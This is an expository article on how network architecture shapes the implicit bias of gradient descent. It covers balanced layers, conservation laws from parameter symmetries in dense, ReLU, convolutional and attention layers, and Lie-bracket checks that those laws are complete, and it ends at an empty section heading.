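# Implicit bias of gradient descent from network architecture: balanced layers, conserved quantities and repeated filters

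## Background: many solutions, one training path

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others, even though no explicit term in the loss favours them. Many papers call it implicit regularisation. It matters for neural networks because they usually have far more adjustable numbers (parameters, or weights) than training examples, so a huge number of settings fit the examples exactly. The architecture, in particular the way the layers multiply together, partly determines which one training reaches.

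A loss L(θ) measures how badly a network with parameters θ fits its training data. For regression, where the targets are numbers, it is usually the average squared error. Gradient descent starts from some θ₀, often random and small, and repeatedly steps downhill:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η∇L(θ_t)

Here ∇L is the vector of partial derivatives of the loss and η is the step size. Let η shrink to zero and the steps merge into a smooth curve, which solves the differential equation

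dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

This is gradient flow. Theorists like it because calculus applies to a curve, and because some statements, such as "this quantity never changes", hold exactly for the curve but only roughly for the steps. Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, point out that many gradient-flow results carry over to finite steps, either through a parallel proof for the discrete case or through a bound on the distance between the two paths. But finite steps also add biases. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, gives the standard example that gradient descent with step size η cannot settle stably at a minimum where the largest curvature of the loss exceeds 2/η, while gradient flow can. Predictions from gradient flow therefore need to be checked against real training runs.

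### Two kinds of redundancy

A model is overparameterised when it has more parameters than its task needs. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) tested a version of the Inception image network with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images, both with their true labels and with random ones. On new images, the network trained on true labels without explicit regularisation scored 85.75%, while the one trained on random labels scored 9.78%, which is chance level. The same architecture can produce both results, so its capacity cannot explain why the network trained on true labels does well on new images.

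One sense of "many solutions" is that different parameters may compute the same function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, illustrate this with a product of two weight matrices, W₂W₁. Replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹, for any invertible matrix g, leaves the product unchanged. The set of all parameter settings that compute one function is called the fibre of that function. No amount of data can distinguish between points on a fibre, because they give the same output on every input.

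Different functions may also agree on the training examples and disagree elsewhere. A linear model with d coefficients and n < d examples has a flat set of exact fits, of dimension at least d − n, and adding data shrinks this set.

Only the disagreement between functions shows up in predictions, so it is tempting to ignore the fibres. That would be a mistake, because the position on a fibre affects how the function moves next. Take the smallest possible case, a model that multiplies its input by ab. The settings (a, b) = (2, 3) and (1, 6) both multiply by 6. If the loss is ℓ(ab), gradient flow gives da/dt = −bℓ′(ab) and db/dt = −aℓ′(ab), and the product rule then gives

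d(ab)/dt = −(a² + b²) ℓ′(ab)

The factor a² + b² is 13 at the first setting and 37 at the second, so the coefficient changes almost three times as fast at the second setting, even though the function and the data are the same. The factor affects only the speed when there is a single coefficient, but when there are several, each with its own factor, the path also bends and can end at a different fit.

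### The simplest implicit bias

In plain linear regression, which has no layers to multiply, the implicit bias takes a few lines to derive. The model is w·x, there are fewer training pairs (x_i, y_i) than coefficients, and training starts at w = 0.

Each example contributes to the gradient its own input x_i times a number. Every step therefore adds a combination of the training inputs to w, and w never leaves their span. Suppose training reaches an exact fit w\*, and let v be any other exact fit. Then (v − w\*)·x_i = y_i − y_i = 0 for every i, so v − w\* is perpendicular to all the inputs, and hence to w\*, which is a combination of them. By Pythagoras,

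‖v‖² = ‖w\*‖² + ‖v − w\*‖²

so w\* is the shortest of all the exact fits. From a start w₀ other than zero, the same argument applied to w − w₀ shows that training ends at the fit closest to w₀.

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the span argument and illustrates it with a data set of one example, x = (1, 2) and y = 1. The weights that fit this example exactly form the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, which contains (1, 0), (0, ½) and (−1, 1). Every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), so training can only move the weights along that direction. Starting from zero, they reach the line at (0.2, 0.4). Starting from (1, 1), they reach it at (0.6, 0.2).

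*A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* (2023) traces the result to a 1996 work by Engl and others, "and possibly earlier". Gunasekar and colleagues show that, as long as training converges to an exact fit, the endpoint does not depend on the step size or on whether each step uses all the examples or a random few, and that momentum does not change it either if training starts from zero. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey from the statistical side, adds that ridge regression, which regularises explicitly by penalising ‖w‖², approaches the same endpoint as the penalty goes to zero.

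Knowing which solution training reaches does not tell us whether that solution generalises well. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* shows that a smaller norm does not guarantee a lower test error. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the smallest-norm fit of a kernel model to raw pixels had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After a wavelet transform of the images, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. How well the solution generalises can also depend on where training starts. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) reports that networks trained first on random labels and then on the true ones end at perfect fits that generalise poorly.

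The argument also applies only if the loss reaches its minimum at some finite w. The logistic loss, common in classification, has no finite minimizer when a linear model can separate the classes. The weights then grow without limit, so researchers study the direction they approach instead.

### Linear networks

A linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear functions that normally sit between the layers. It multiplies its input by one matrix after another, which is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, so depth adds no expressive power. Because it can compute only linear functions, it is a poor choice for hard practical problems.

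Deep linear networks compute only linear functions, but theorists study them because their training is nonlinear. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) wrote out the gradient flow for two layers and found coupled equations with up to cubic interactions between the weights. Cohen and Razin give a short proof that the loss is also not convex (bowl-shaped) as a function of the layers, even if it is convex as a function of their product. When every layer is zero, changing any one layer leaves the product at zero, so all the partial derivatives vanish. A convex function has its minimum wherever its gradient vanishes, so the loss is not convex in the layers unless the zero function happens to be the best fit.

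The two-parameter model ab already behaves differently from a single weight w. Let the target be 1 and the loss half the squared error, and start with a = b and a product of 0.001. The product u = ab then obeys du/dt = 2u(1 − u), whereas a single weight obeys dw/dt = 1 − w. Starting from the same value, the single weight rises immediately and reaches 0.9 at time 2.3. The product is still on a plateau at that time, near 0.09, then rises rapidly and reaches 0.9 at about 4.6. Saxe and colleagues compared curves of this shape with simulations of a nonlinear (tanh) network on the same task and found a reasonable match, though they thought the match would depend on the problem.

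Architecture affects which solution training reaches, as well as the timing. According to results Vardi collects, a two-layer linear network with full weight matrices and infinitesimally small initial weights ends at the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, just as plain regression does. A diagonal linear network gives each coefficient its own parameters, such as w_i = p_i² − q_i². When it starts from tiny equal weights, it ends at the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. On the data set x = (1, 2), y = 1, the first network ends near (0.2, 0.4) and the second near (0, ½). Both networks can compute every linear function of two inputs, and they differ only in how they multiply their parameters to form the coefficients.

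It is unclear how much of this carries over to practical networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, still count linear networks among the most useful solvable models. They cite behaviour that linear networks share with nonlinear ones, including sudden transitions in training and a strong dependence on the starting weights. They also say that no unified theory yet covers models that are nonlinear in both the data and the parameters.

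### Maps, ranks and filters

Write W₁, …, W_N for the weight matrices of a linear network with N layers. The product W = W_N···W₁ is its end-to-end map. Parameter space is the set of all choices of the layers, and function space is the set of all end-to-end maps that those choices can produce. The loss on function space is ℓ(W). Training takes place in parameter space, on

L(W₁, …, W_N) = ℓ(W_N···W₁)

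which *The geometry of the deep linear network* (2024) calls the lifted loss. Usually ℓ is convex, and the complications come from the product. For the squared loss and wide enough layers they are milder than one might fear: Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, describe a landscape with infinitely many global minima and saddle points and no other local minima.

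Any matrix can be written as a sum W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where the u's are perpendicular unit vectors, as are the v's, and the σ's are positive numbers called singular values. An input along v_i comes out along u_i, stretched by σ_i. The rank of W is the number of terms, so a rank-one matrix sends every input to a multiple of the same vector. A hidden layer with only r units caps the rank of W at r. If all the hidden layers are wide, there is no cap, and any tendency towards low rank has to come from training. The squared norm ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. Depth makes these quantities harder to follow than in the diagonal case because, as *Compressive Sensing* (2026) notes, matrices do not commute and the singular vectors generally change along with the singular values.

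In a linear convolutional network, each layer slides a short weight vector, its filter, along the input in steps of a fixed size, the stride. At each position, the layer outputs the inner product of the filter with the part of the input that the filter covers. The layer is therefore a matrix that repeats the same few numbers in every row. The end-to-end map is also a convolution, with a longer filter.

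With stride one, composing layers amounts to multiplying polynomials, a translation that *On the Geometry and Optimization of Polynomial Convolutional Networks* (2024) uses throughout. The filters (a, b) and (c, d) become a + bx and c + dx, and the coefficients of their product give the end-to-end filter (ac, ad + bc, bd). Some end-to-end filters may therefore be impossible to produce. For example, two filters of length two cannot produce (1, 0, 1), because 1 + x² has no real linear factors.

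Larger strides can cost more. *Function Space and Critical Points of Linear Convolutional Networks* (2023) gives the size of the end-to-end filter, for layer sizes k₁, …, k_N and strides s₁, …, s_N, as

k = k₁ + Σ_{j≥2} (k_j − 1) s₁···s_{j−1}

A filter (a, b, c) with stride two, followed by a filter (d, e), gives the end-to-end filter (ad, bd, cd + ae, be, ce), of size 3 + 1·2 = 5. Its entries, p₁ to p₅, always satisfy p₁p₄² + p₂²p₅ = p₂p₃p₄. The network therefore cannot produce the filter (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), for which the left side is 2 and the right side is 1. The function space is a curved surface of lower dimension inside the space of all filters of size five. *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* (2021) shows that with stride one, the function space keeps its full dimension and only inequalities bound it. Convolutional networks are worth this closer look because theory predicts that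 training often leaves them with repeated filters across their layers.

### Four questions, in order

*A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) criticizes this literature because most results treat only one architecture at a time. The analyses still have much in common, and one can ask the same four questions about a new architecture.

1. What does gradient flow conserve? In the model ab, the value of the product leaves the factor a² + b² open. One more number, fixed at the start of training, would pin it down. Layered products supply such numbers, and the layers are balanced when the conserved difference between each adjacent pair is zero.
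2. Is the list of conserved quantities complete? If one is missing, the analysis treats as free some motion that training cannot make.
3. How does the function move? With enough conserved quantities, the equations for the separate layers collapse into one differential equation for W.
4. Where does it end? For plain regression the answer was the fit closest to the start. For a product of layers one looks for whatever takes the place of that distance, if anything does.

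## Finding the conserved quantities of an architecture

A conserved quantity of gradient flow is a function of the parameters that keeps its initial value throughout training. If it comes from the architecture alone, it is conserved for every data set and every differentiable loss. The usual way to find one has three steps.

1. Find a continuous family of changes to the parameters, such as scaling one layer up and another down, that leaves the network's function unchanged.
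2. Differentiate the loss along this family. The loss stays the same, so its gradient is perpendicular to the direction of the change. Call that direction v(θ). Gradient flow moves straight against the gradient, so its velocity is also perpendicular to v(θ).
3. Integrate, which means finding a function Q whose gradient is v(θ). Training cannot change Q, because

dQ/dt = ∇Q(θ)·dθ/dt = −v(θ)·∇L(θ) = 0

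The same reasoning covers training on random batches of examples, as long as the steps are tiny. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neural Mechanics* that the gradient on any batch is also perpendicular to v(θ), so sampling noise never pushes the parameters in that direction.

### Two parameters

Take f(x) = abx, where b is the first layer and a the second. Multiplying a by κ and dividing b by κ leaves the product alone. The derivative of (κa, b/κ) with respect to κ, at κ = 1, is (a, −b), so step two gives

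a ∂L/∂a − b ∂L/∂b = 0

Under gradient flow the partial derivatives are −da/dt and −db/dt, so a da/dt − b db/dt = 0. The left side is half the time derivative of the imbalance λ = a² − b², so λ never changes. Saxe and colleagues stated this law in 2013 and described how the parameters travel along a hyperbola of constant λ until they meet the curve on which ab equals the target.

The conservation law is enough to compute where training ends. Let the target be ab = 1 and start at (2, 0.1), where λ = a² − b² = 3.99. At the end b = 1/a, so a² − 1/a² = 3.99, which gives a² ≈ 4.227. Training therefore ends near (2.056, 0.486). From (0.1, 0.1) the imbalance is zero, so a and b stay equal and training ends at (1, 1). Both endpoints give the same function. Unlike in plain regression, training from (2, 0.1) does not end at the exact fit closest to the start. The point (2.087, 0.479) also has product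 1 and is slightly closer.

The imbalance also settles how fast the product moves. That speed depends on a² + b², and

(a² + b²)² = λ² + 4(ab)²

so λ and the product determine it together. The earlier settings (2, 3) and (1, 6) have imbalances −5 and −35, and the formula returns their speed factors of 13 and 37.

A fixed λ also keeps the weights from growing without limit along the curve ab = 1. This curve includes points like (1000, 0.001), where a tiny change in b has a huge effect on the product. Because of such points, some researchers studying matrix factorisation, the problem of writing a matrix as a product UVᵀ, added a penalty on the imbalance to the loss. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* that the penalty is unnecessary. Plain gradient descent with a small random start and suitably shrinking steps keeps the imbalance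 small and, with high probability, gets within a chosen error of the target matrix.

### Dense linear layers

For linear layers, the change to use is the familiar one of inserting an invertible matrix g, which turns W_j into gW_j and W_{j+1} into W_{j+1}g⁻¹. Let g = I + εM, where ε is tiny and M is any square matrix. To first order, W_j changes by εMW_j and W_{j+1} by −εW_{j+1}M. Write G_j for the matrix of partial derivatives of the loss with respect to W_j. Since the loss does not change,

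tr(M W_j G_jᵀ) − tr(M G_{j+1}ᵀ W_{j+1}) = 0

This holds for every M, which is possible only if W_jG_jᵀ = G_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1}. Under gradient flow dW_j/dt = −G_j, so

W_j (dW_j/dt)ᵀ = (dW_{j+1}/dt)ᵀ W_{j+1}

Now add to each side its own transpose. The left side becomes the time derivative of W_jW_jᵀ and the right side that of W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1}. The imbalance

W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ

is therefore constant.

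In *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018) proved this law for linear networks of any depth. Du and colleagues then noticed that the proof needs only two consecutive layers with no nonlinearity between them. The rest of the network can have any form because the derivation above uses only the product W_{j+1}W_j.

With h hidden units between the layers, the imbalance is a symmetric h × h matrix. Each hidden unit's diagonal entry is the squared norm of its outgoing weights minus that of its incoming weights, and these entries add up to ‖W_{j+1}‖² − ‖W_j‖². The off-diagonal entries also depend on the angles between different units' weight vectors, so zero imbalance is a strong condition. Balanced layers have the same nonzero singular values, and the corresponding left singular vectors of W_j can be taken as the right singular vectors of W_{j+1}.

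### ReLU layers

The ReLU, max(z, 0), is a standard nonlinearity between layers, and it destroys most of this symmetry. Mixing the hidden units with a matrix before the ReLU generally has a different effect from mixing them afterwards. But ReLU(κz) = κ·ReLU(z) for any positive κ, so one can still multiply all the weights entering a hidden neuron by κ and divide all the weights leaving it by κ. The calculation then runs exactly as for ab, and for each hidden neuron

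‖w_in‖² − ‖w_out‖² = constant

If the neuron has a bias (a trainable constant added to its input), the bias counts as one of the incoming weights. Up to sign, the conserved quantities are the diagonal entries of the matrix law. The off-diagonal entries no longer stay constant.

Du and colleagues proved the per-neuron law using the chain rule rather than symmetry. Their proof also covers z = 0, where the ReLU has no derivative, because it relies only on the identity φ′(z)z = φ(z), which holds at z = 0 for any choice of φ′(0).

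Some nonlinearities have no symmetry that this procedure can use. For tanh, the survey by Zhao and colleagues lists a sign flip, in which reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a neuron leaves the function unchanged. The flip can't be made gradually, so there is no derivative to take in step two. The same is true of swapping two neurons.

### Convolutional layers

In a linear convolutional network with one filter per layer, the end-to-end filter is linear in each of the filters w₁, …, w_N separately. Multiplying w_i by κ and dividing w_j by κ changes nothing, so

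‖w_i‖² − ‖w_j‖² = constant

for any two layers. *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* proves this as its Proposition 5.13, for stride one, by the same rescaling, which in fact works for any stride. The law itself is older. In 2018 Du and colleagues had already proved it for adjacent layers with any pattern of missing or shared weights, with ReLUs between them or without.

The norm here is that of the filter, with each weight counted once, and this is easy to get wrong if one thinks of a convolution as a matrix. Take the filters (a, b) and (c, d) acting on three inputs. The first layer is the matrix with rows (a, b, 0) and (0, a, b), and the second is the single row (c, d). A dense network that started from these matrices would conserve three numbers, one of which is cd − ab. In the convolutional network, the shared weights have to move together, and the chain rule gives

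d(cd − ab)/dt = (ad − bc)(g₃ − g₁)

where g₁ and g₃ are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the first and last entries of the end-to-end filter. This is usually not zero. Nor does the difference between the squared norms of the two matrices stay constant, because it counts a² + b² twice. Only c² + d² − a² − b² survives.

Weight sharing removes conservation laws because it removes symmetries. A matrix g inserted between the layers would have to leave both of them convolutions, and hardly any matrix does. At stride one, the layers are factors of the end-to-end polynomial, and a polynomial factorises in only one way, up to constants and the grouping of its factors. *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* concludes that the weight settings that produce a given nonzero end-to-end filter form finitely many families, each made up of the rescalings of one factorisation. Rescaling is therefore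 the only continuous change that preserves the filter. For two filters of length two whose product has two distinct real roots, there are four such families, all of them curves, because either factor can come first and κ can be positive or negative.

N filters therefore give N − 1 independent laws, however long the filters are. By comparison, two dense layers connected through 100 hidden units have an imbalance matrix with 5,050 separate entries if the layers are linear, and 100 per-neuron laws if there is a ReLU between them.

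A linear convolutional network has few conservation laws, but they constrain its weights strongly. *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* shows that the end-to-end filter and the N − 1 imbalances together leave only finitely many possibilities for the individual filters. But in a dense linear network with two or more hidden units, a continuous range of weights gives the same end-to-end matrix and imbalance.

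Practical convolutional networks have many filters per layer, each producing one channel. With ReLUs between layers, one can rescale each hidden channel separately, so each channel has its own conservation law. Without ReLUs, one can mix the channels with any invertible matrix, so the matrix law applies again, with one row and column per channel.

### Shifts, scales and attention

The same three steps work for other components of modern networks.

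| Component | Change that leaves the output the same | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax after the last layer | Add one number to all the weights attached to one input of that layer | The sum of those weights |
| Batch normalisation after a neuron | Multiply the neuron's incoming weights by κ > 0 | Their squared norm |
| Activation with φ(κz) = κ^α φ(z) | Multiply incoming weights by κ, divide outgoing weights by κ^α | ‖w_in‖² − α‖w_out‖² |
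| Attention head | Replace W_Q with W_Q g⁻¹ and W_K with W_K gᵀ | W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K |

Kunin and colleagues worked out the conservation laws for softmax and batch normalisation. A softmax turns a list of scores z_i into probabilities proportional to e^{z_i}. Adding the same constant to every score multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels. The direction v is therefore a vector of ones, which is the gradient of the plain sum, so the sum is conserved. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of a neuron's input over a batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation, so the overall scale of the incoming weights does not affect the result. Here v is the weight vector, and the weights move on a sphere around the origin. Kunin and colleagues counted 12,751 such conserved combinations in a version of VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, with batch normalisation.

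The attention row applies to the transformer. In the original form of attention, the scores that determine how much one token draws on another depend on the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K only through the product W_QW_Kᵀ. The survey by Zhao and colleagues gives the corresponding symmetry. With it, the derivation for dense linear layers applies unchanged, even though the scores pass through a softmax.

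### Rotations

Step three does not always succeed. *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2022) analyses the case where the symmetry acts linearly, so that v(θ) = Mθ for a fixed matrix M. If M is symmetric, Mθ is the gradient of ½θᵀMθ, and gradient flow conserves that quantity. If M is antisymmetric (Mᵀ = −M), it generates rotations, and θᵀMθ is zero for every θ, so its conservation gives no information about the parameters.

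Their example is a network with a radial activation, which stretches or shrinks the whole vector of hidden values by an amount that depends only on its length. One can rotate the hidden layer of such a network without changing its function. The method gave them no conserved quantity, only a differential equation. Pick two hidden units, and for each input and each output of the network plot its two weights to those units as a point in the plane, at distance r_i from the origin and angle φ_i. Then

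Σ r_i² dφ_i/dt = 0

In mechanics, r² dφ/dt is the angular momentum of a particle of unit mass, so the points' angular momenta sum to zero. If there were only one point, its angle would be conserved. With two or more, one point can turn clockwise while another turns anticlockwise, and no function of the positions has a gradient that is aligned with the constraint everywhere.

Dense linear layers have the same gap. The matrix M in their derivation can be any h × h matrix, so there are h² independent directions. Adding the transposes kept the h(h + 1)/2 symmetric directions and discarded the h(h − 1)/2 rotations. With 100 hidden units, 4,950 of the 10,000 directions yield no conservation law.

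### The link to Noether's theorem

Saxe and colleagues attributed the conservation of a² − b² to Noether's theorem, and many later papers make the same connection. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that every differentiable symmetry of a physical system's action has a corresponding conserved quantity. The action is the integral over time of a Lagrangian, a function of positions and velocities. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) objects that gradient flow does not come from a Lagrangian, so the theorem does not directly apply.

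In mechanics, forces determine a particle's acceleration, and the particle can start with any velocity. In gradient flow, the gradient determines the velocity, so the equation is first-order. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss therefore keeps its position, whereas a particle on a flat, frictionless table keeps its momentum. Similarly, rotational symmetry means that a planet keeps whatever angular momentum it started with, but under gradient flow the same symmetry makes the total angular momentum zero from the start.

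One can apply the theorem properly by treating training as a second-order system, with inertia and friction, that approximates gradient flow. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) uses this approach to derive an equation for how the would-be conserved quantity changes when the kinetic part of the Lagrangian lacks the symmetry. *Noether* (2021) also starts from the theorem and recovers the balance equations for consecutive linear layers. Zhao and colleagues (2022) let the inertia go to zero and found that the theorem reduces to the perpendicularity condition of step two. The theorem does not guarantee that the integration in step three is possible, so a rotation can be a symmetry and still give no conserved quantity.

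### Gradient flow preserves balance and does not create it

Du and colleagues prove that training preserves any imbalance the layers start with, although their paper is subtitled "Layers are Automatically Balanced". The layers usually grow during training, so the same imbalance becomes smaller relative to their size.

Suppose the model ab starts at (0.2, 0.1). The squared weights are 0.04 and 0.01, so their difference λ is 0.03 and their ratio is 4. If the target is 1, training ends near (1.008, 0.993), where the difference is still 0.03 but the ratio has fallen to 1.03. If the target is 0.01, the weights shrink and training ends near (0.182, 0.055), where the difference is still 0.03 but the ratio has risen to about 11. The first run appears to balance the weights only because the target is large compared with their starting values.

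In the same paper, Du and colleagues show the effect in a three-layer ReLU network. They drew all the weights with variance 10⁻⁴, which for their layer sizes gives expected squared norms of 10, 1 and 0.1. After 10,000 steps the squared norms were 55.50, 45.65 and 45.46. The difference between the first two grew from about 9 to 9.85, a modest drift of the kind that finite steps cause, while their ratio fell from about 10 to 1.2.

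This is why theorems that assume balanced layers so often also assume small initial weights. Arora and colleagues assume an imbalance of exactly zero and note that weights close enough to zero approximately satisfy this. Dividing all the initial weights by 10 divides the imbalance by 100, while the final size of the layers depends mainly on the target.

Du and colleagues list Kaiming initialisation, a common scheme for ReLU networks, among those that produce small differences, but whether it does depends on the layer widths. The scheme draws each weight with variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the layer, so the expected squared norm of a layer is twice its number of outputs. A layer with 100 outputs followed by one with 10 starts with squared norms of about 200 and 20.

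Removing an imbalance requires something beyond the gradient of the loss, such as weight decay, which adds a term −cθ to the flow and so pulls every weight towards zero. In the limit of small steps, the equations of Kunin and colleagues then imply that the difference of squared norms shrinks in proportion to e^{−2ct}.

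## Checking that no conserved quantity is missing

Searching for symmetries finds only the conserved quantities whose symmetries someone has thought of. In *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023) showed how to count conserved quantities without knowing any symmetries. They take every direction in which training on some data set could move the parameters, and calculate the dimension of the region that combinations of these moves can reach. The number of independent conserved quantities is the number of parameters minus this dimension.

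If training conserves λ, it also conserves λ² and e^λ, which add no information, so only independent conservation laws should be counted. Marcotte and colleagues call laws independent when their gradients are linearly independent at every point. A list of independent laws is complete if no other law can be added without losing independence. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* notes that any other law is then, at least locally, a function of those on the list.

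### The pushes that data can give

By the chain rule, the loss gradient for one training example is the product of the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, which depend on the input x, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. For squared error, the second factor is proportional to output minus target, so a suitable target can make it any vector. The possible loss gradients at θ are therefore all linear combinations of the output derivatives, over all inputs x. A quantity Q stays constant for every data set exactly when ∇Q is orthogonal to all of these gradients at every θ.

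If there are D parameters and the directions in which training can push them span k dimensions, the gradients of the conserved quantities must lie in the remaining D − k dimensions, so at most D − k of these quantities can be independent.

For the model abx, the gradient of the output with respect to (a, b) is (bx, ax), which is a multiple of (b, a) for every x. At a given (a, b), these gradients span one of the two dimensions of parameter space, so there is only one independent conserved quantity, λ = a² − b².

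Even here, completeness holds only locally. The curve a² − b² = 4 has two separate branches, one with a ≥ 2 and one with a ≤ −2, and training cannot jump between them. The function that equals λ² where a > |b| and zero everywhere else is continuously differentiable and constant during training, but it is not a function of λ, because it takes different values on the two branches. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) raise this point with the same model in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* and state their theorems separately for each connected piece.

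### Alternating two pushes

D − k is only an upper bound because pushes can combine into a motion that none of them provides alone. In parallel parking, for example, a car cannot move sideways, but alternating between steering and driving gets it into the space beside it.

Let χ₁ and χ₂ be two pushes whose directions vary from point to point. Make four short moves, each of duration ε: along χ₂, along χ₁, back along χ₂ and back along χ₁. If the directions were the same everywhere, the moves would cancel. In general they leave a displacement of about ε²[χ₁, χ₂], where

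[χ₁, χ₂] = (∂χ₁)χ₂ − (∂χ₂)χ₁

and ∂χ is the matrix of partial derivatives of χ. This is the Lie bracket.

A conserved quantity has to keep its value on any data set, so it also keeps its value if the data set is swapped halfway through. It therefore stays constant during each of the four moves, even though a single run of gradient flow does not make them, and so it cannot vary along the bracket. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) gives a short algebraic proof. Differentiating ∇Q·χ₁ = 0 along χ₂ and ∇Q·χ₂ = 0 along χ₁ gives two equations that contain the same term in the second derivatives of Q. Subtracting one from the other leaves ∇Q·[χ₁, χ₂] = 0.

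The procedure then adds all brackets to the list of pushes, then brackets with those brackets, until the dimension of their span stops growing. If it settles at k throughout a neighbourhood of θ, there are exactly D − k independent laws near θ. This follows from Frobenius' theorem, which implies that a set of directions closed under brackets fits together into k-dimensional surfaces. The laws are the coordinates that distinguish these surfaces.

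### A count by hand

The smallest interesting case is a linear network with one input, two hidden units and two outputs. Hidden unit i has an incoming weight v_i and outgoing weights p_i and q_i. With p = (p₁, p₂), and q and v defined in the same way, the network multiplies its input by p·v for the first output and by q·v for the second. The gradients of these two coefficients, with the parameters in the order (p, q, v), are

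χ₁ = (v, 0, p) and χ₂ = (0, v, q)

With six parameters and two pushes, there can be at most four independent laws. The imbalance matrix has only three distinct entries, so one law seems to be missing: the entries are p₁² + q₁² − v₁², p₂² + q₂² − v₂² and p₁p₂ + q₁q₂ − v₁v₂.

The bracket shows that none is. A short calculation gives

[χ₁, χ₂] = (q, −p, 0)

which rotates the outgoing weights and leaves the incoming ones alone. Unless p, q and v are all parallel, this is a new, third direction. Further brackets add nothing: combining it with χ₁ returns χ₂, and combining it with χ₂ returns −χ₁. The dimension is 3, and 6 − 3 = 3 laws.

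The third direction appears in an example that starts with p = (1, 0), q = (0, 1) and v = (0, 0), where the network outputs zero. After four moves of duration 0.1, v is back within about 0.001 of zero and the output is again almost zero, but p is now about (1, 0.01) and q about (−0.01, 1). A fourth independent conserved quantity would have to change along this rotation and also stay constant during every move that produced it.

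Marcotte and colleagues counted the independent conservation laws for every two-layer linear network, assuming that the matrix of all the weights, with one column per hidden unit, has full rank. The entries of the imbalance matrix always give all the laws, but they are not always independent. Let s be the number of inputs plus the number of outputs, and r the number of hidden units. If r is at most s, all r(r + 1)/2 entries are independent. If r is larger, only s(2r + 1 − s)/2 of them are. With 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, 1,810 of the 5,050 entries are independent. This matches the network's 2,000 parameters, since the data give 100 directions in which training can move the weights directly, brackets add another 90, and the laws account for the remaining 1,810.

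With a ReLU between the layers, the brackets add no new directions. Two inputs can lie so close together on opposite sides of the boundary where one neuron switches on that no other neuron switches between them, so the data can move each neuron's weights separately. The weights of a neuron with m incoming and n outgoing connections can move in n + m − 1 independent directions, which leaves one conservation law, the difference of squared norms. The proof requires that no two neurons switch at the same boundary. The off-diagonal entries of the imbalance matrix, which linear layers conserve, are therefore not conserved with a ReLU, and no undiscovered symmetry could change that.

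The check does not need brackets for linear convolutional networks with stride one either. N filters of sizes k₁, …, k_N produce an end-to-end filter with k₁ + … + k_N − (N − 1) entries. Depending on the data, the loss gradient can point along any one of these entries, and the corresponding directions in parameter space are linearly independent as long as no two filters share a polynomial factor. Since there are k₁ + … + k_N parameters, at most N − 1 independent quantities can be conserved, and the N − 1 differences of squared norms reach that bound.

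### What the software confirmed

For networks with more than two layers, the vector fields are polynomials, and taking Lie brackets repeatedly can raise their degree without limit. The 2023 paper left the theory of these deeper networks open. But the dimension of the space the vector fields span at any given point cannot exceed the number of parameters, so a computer can find it.

Marcotte and colleagues wrote such a program in SageMath, a computer algebra system. They ran it on 50 random ReLU architectures and 50 random linear ones, with depths from 2 to 5. The widths ranged from 2 to 10 for the ReLU networks and from 2 to 6 for the linear ones, and about half of the ReLU networks had biases. In every case the number of independent laws equalled the number already known. A second program searched for degree-two polynomial laws and recovered all the known ones on ten smaller architectures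 of each kind.

This is good evidence for plain stacks of layers, though the networks are tiny and other components were not tested. In their June 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues wrote that it was still unknown whether the laws derived from symmetries are complete in other architectures.

### Residual blocks and single-head attention

In a residual network, a skip connection adds each block's input x to its output g(θ, x), giving x + g(θ, x). Since x does not depend on the parameters θ, adding it leaves the derivatives with respect to θ unchanged, and so the pushes and the conservation laws are the same as for g alone. Marcotte and colleagues used this in 2025 to reduce the analysis of residual networks to that of their blocks.

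They then count the laws of several blocks. Two convolutional layers with a ReLU between them have exactly one law per hidden channel. It is the total squared norm of the filters leaving the channel minus that of the filters entering it. For a final layer followed by a softmax, the only laws are the sums of weights given earlier. For a single attention head, every law follows from two imbalances, one between the query and key matrices and one between the value and output matrices.

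The conservation laws that involve only the weights of one block in a deep network are exactly those the block has in isolation. The last layer of one residual block and the first layer of the next have no nonlinearity between them, so in a plain network they would have a conserved imbalance. In a residual network, the earlier layer's output also travels along the skip connection, so multiplying that layer by a matrix can no longer be cancelled by multiplying the next layer by its inverse. Marcotte and colleagues prove, for convolutional residual networks whose filters are as wide as the input, that no conservation law involves only these two layers.

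### GELU, SwiGLU, rotary encoding and mixtures of experts

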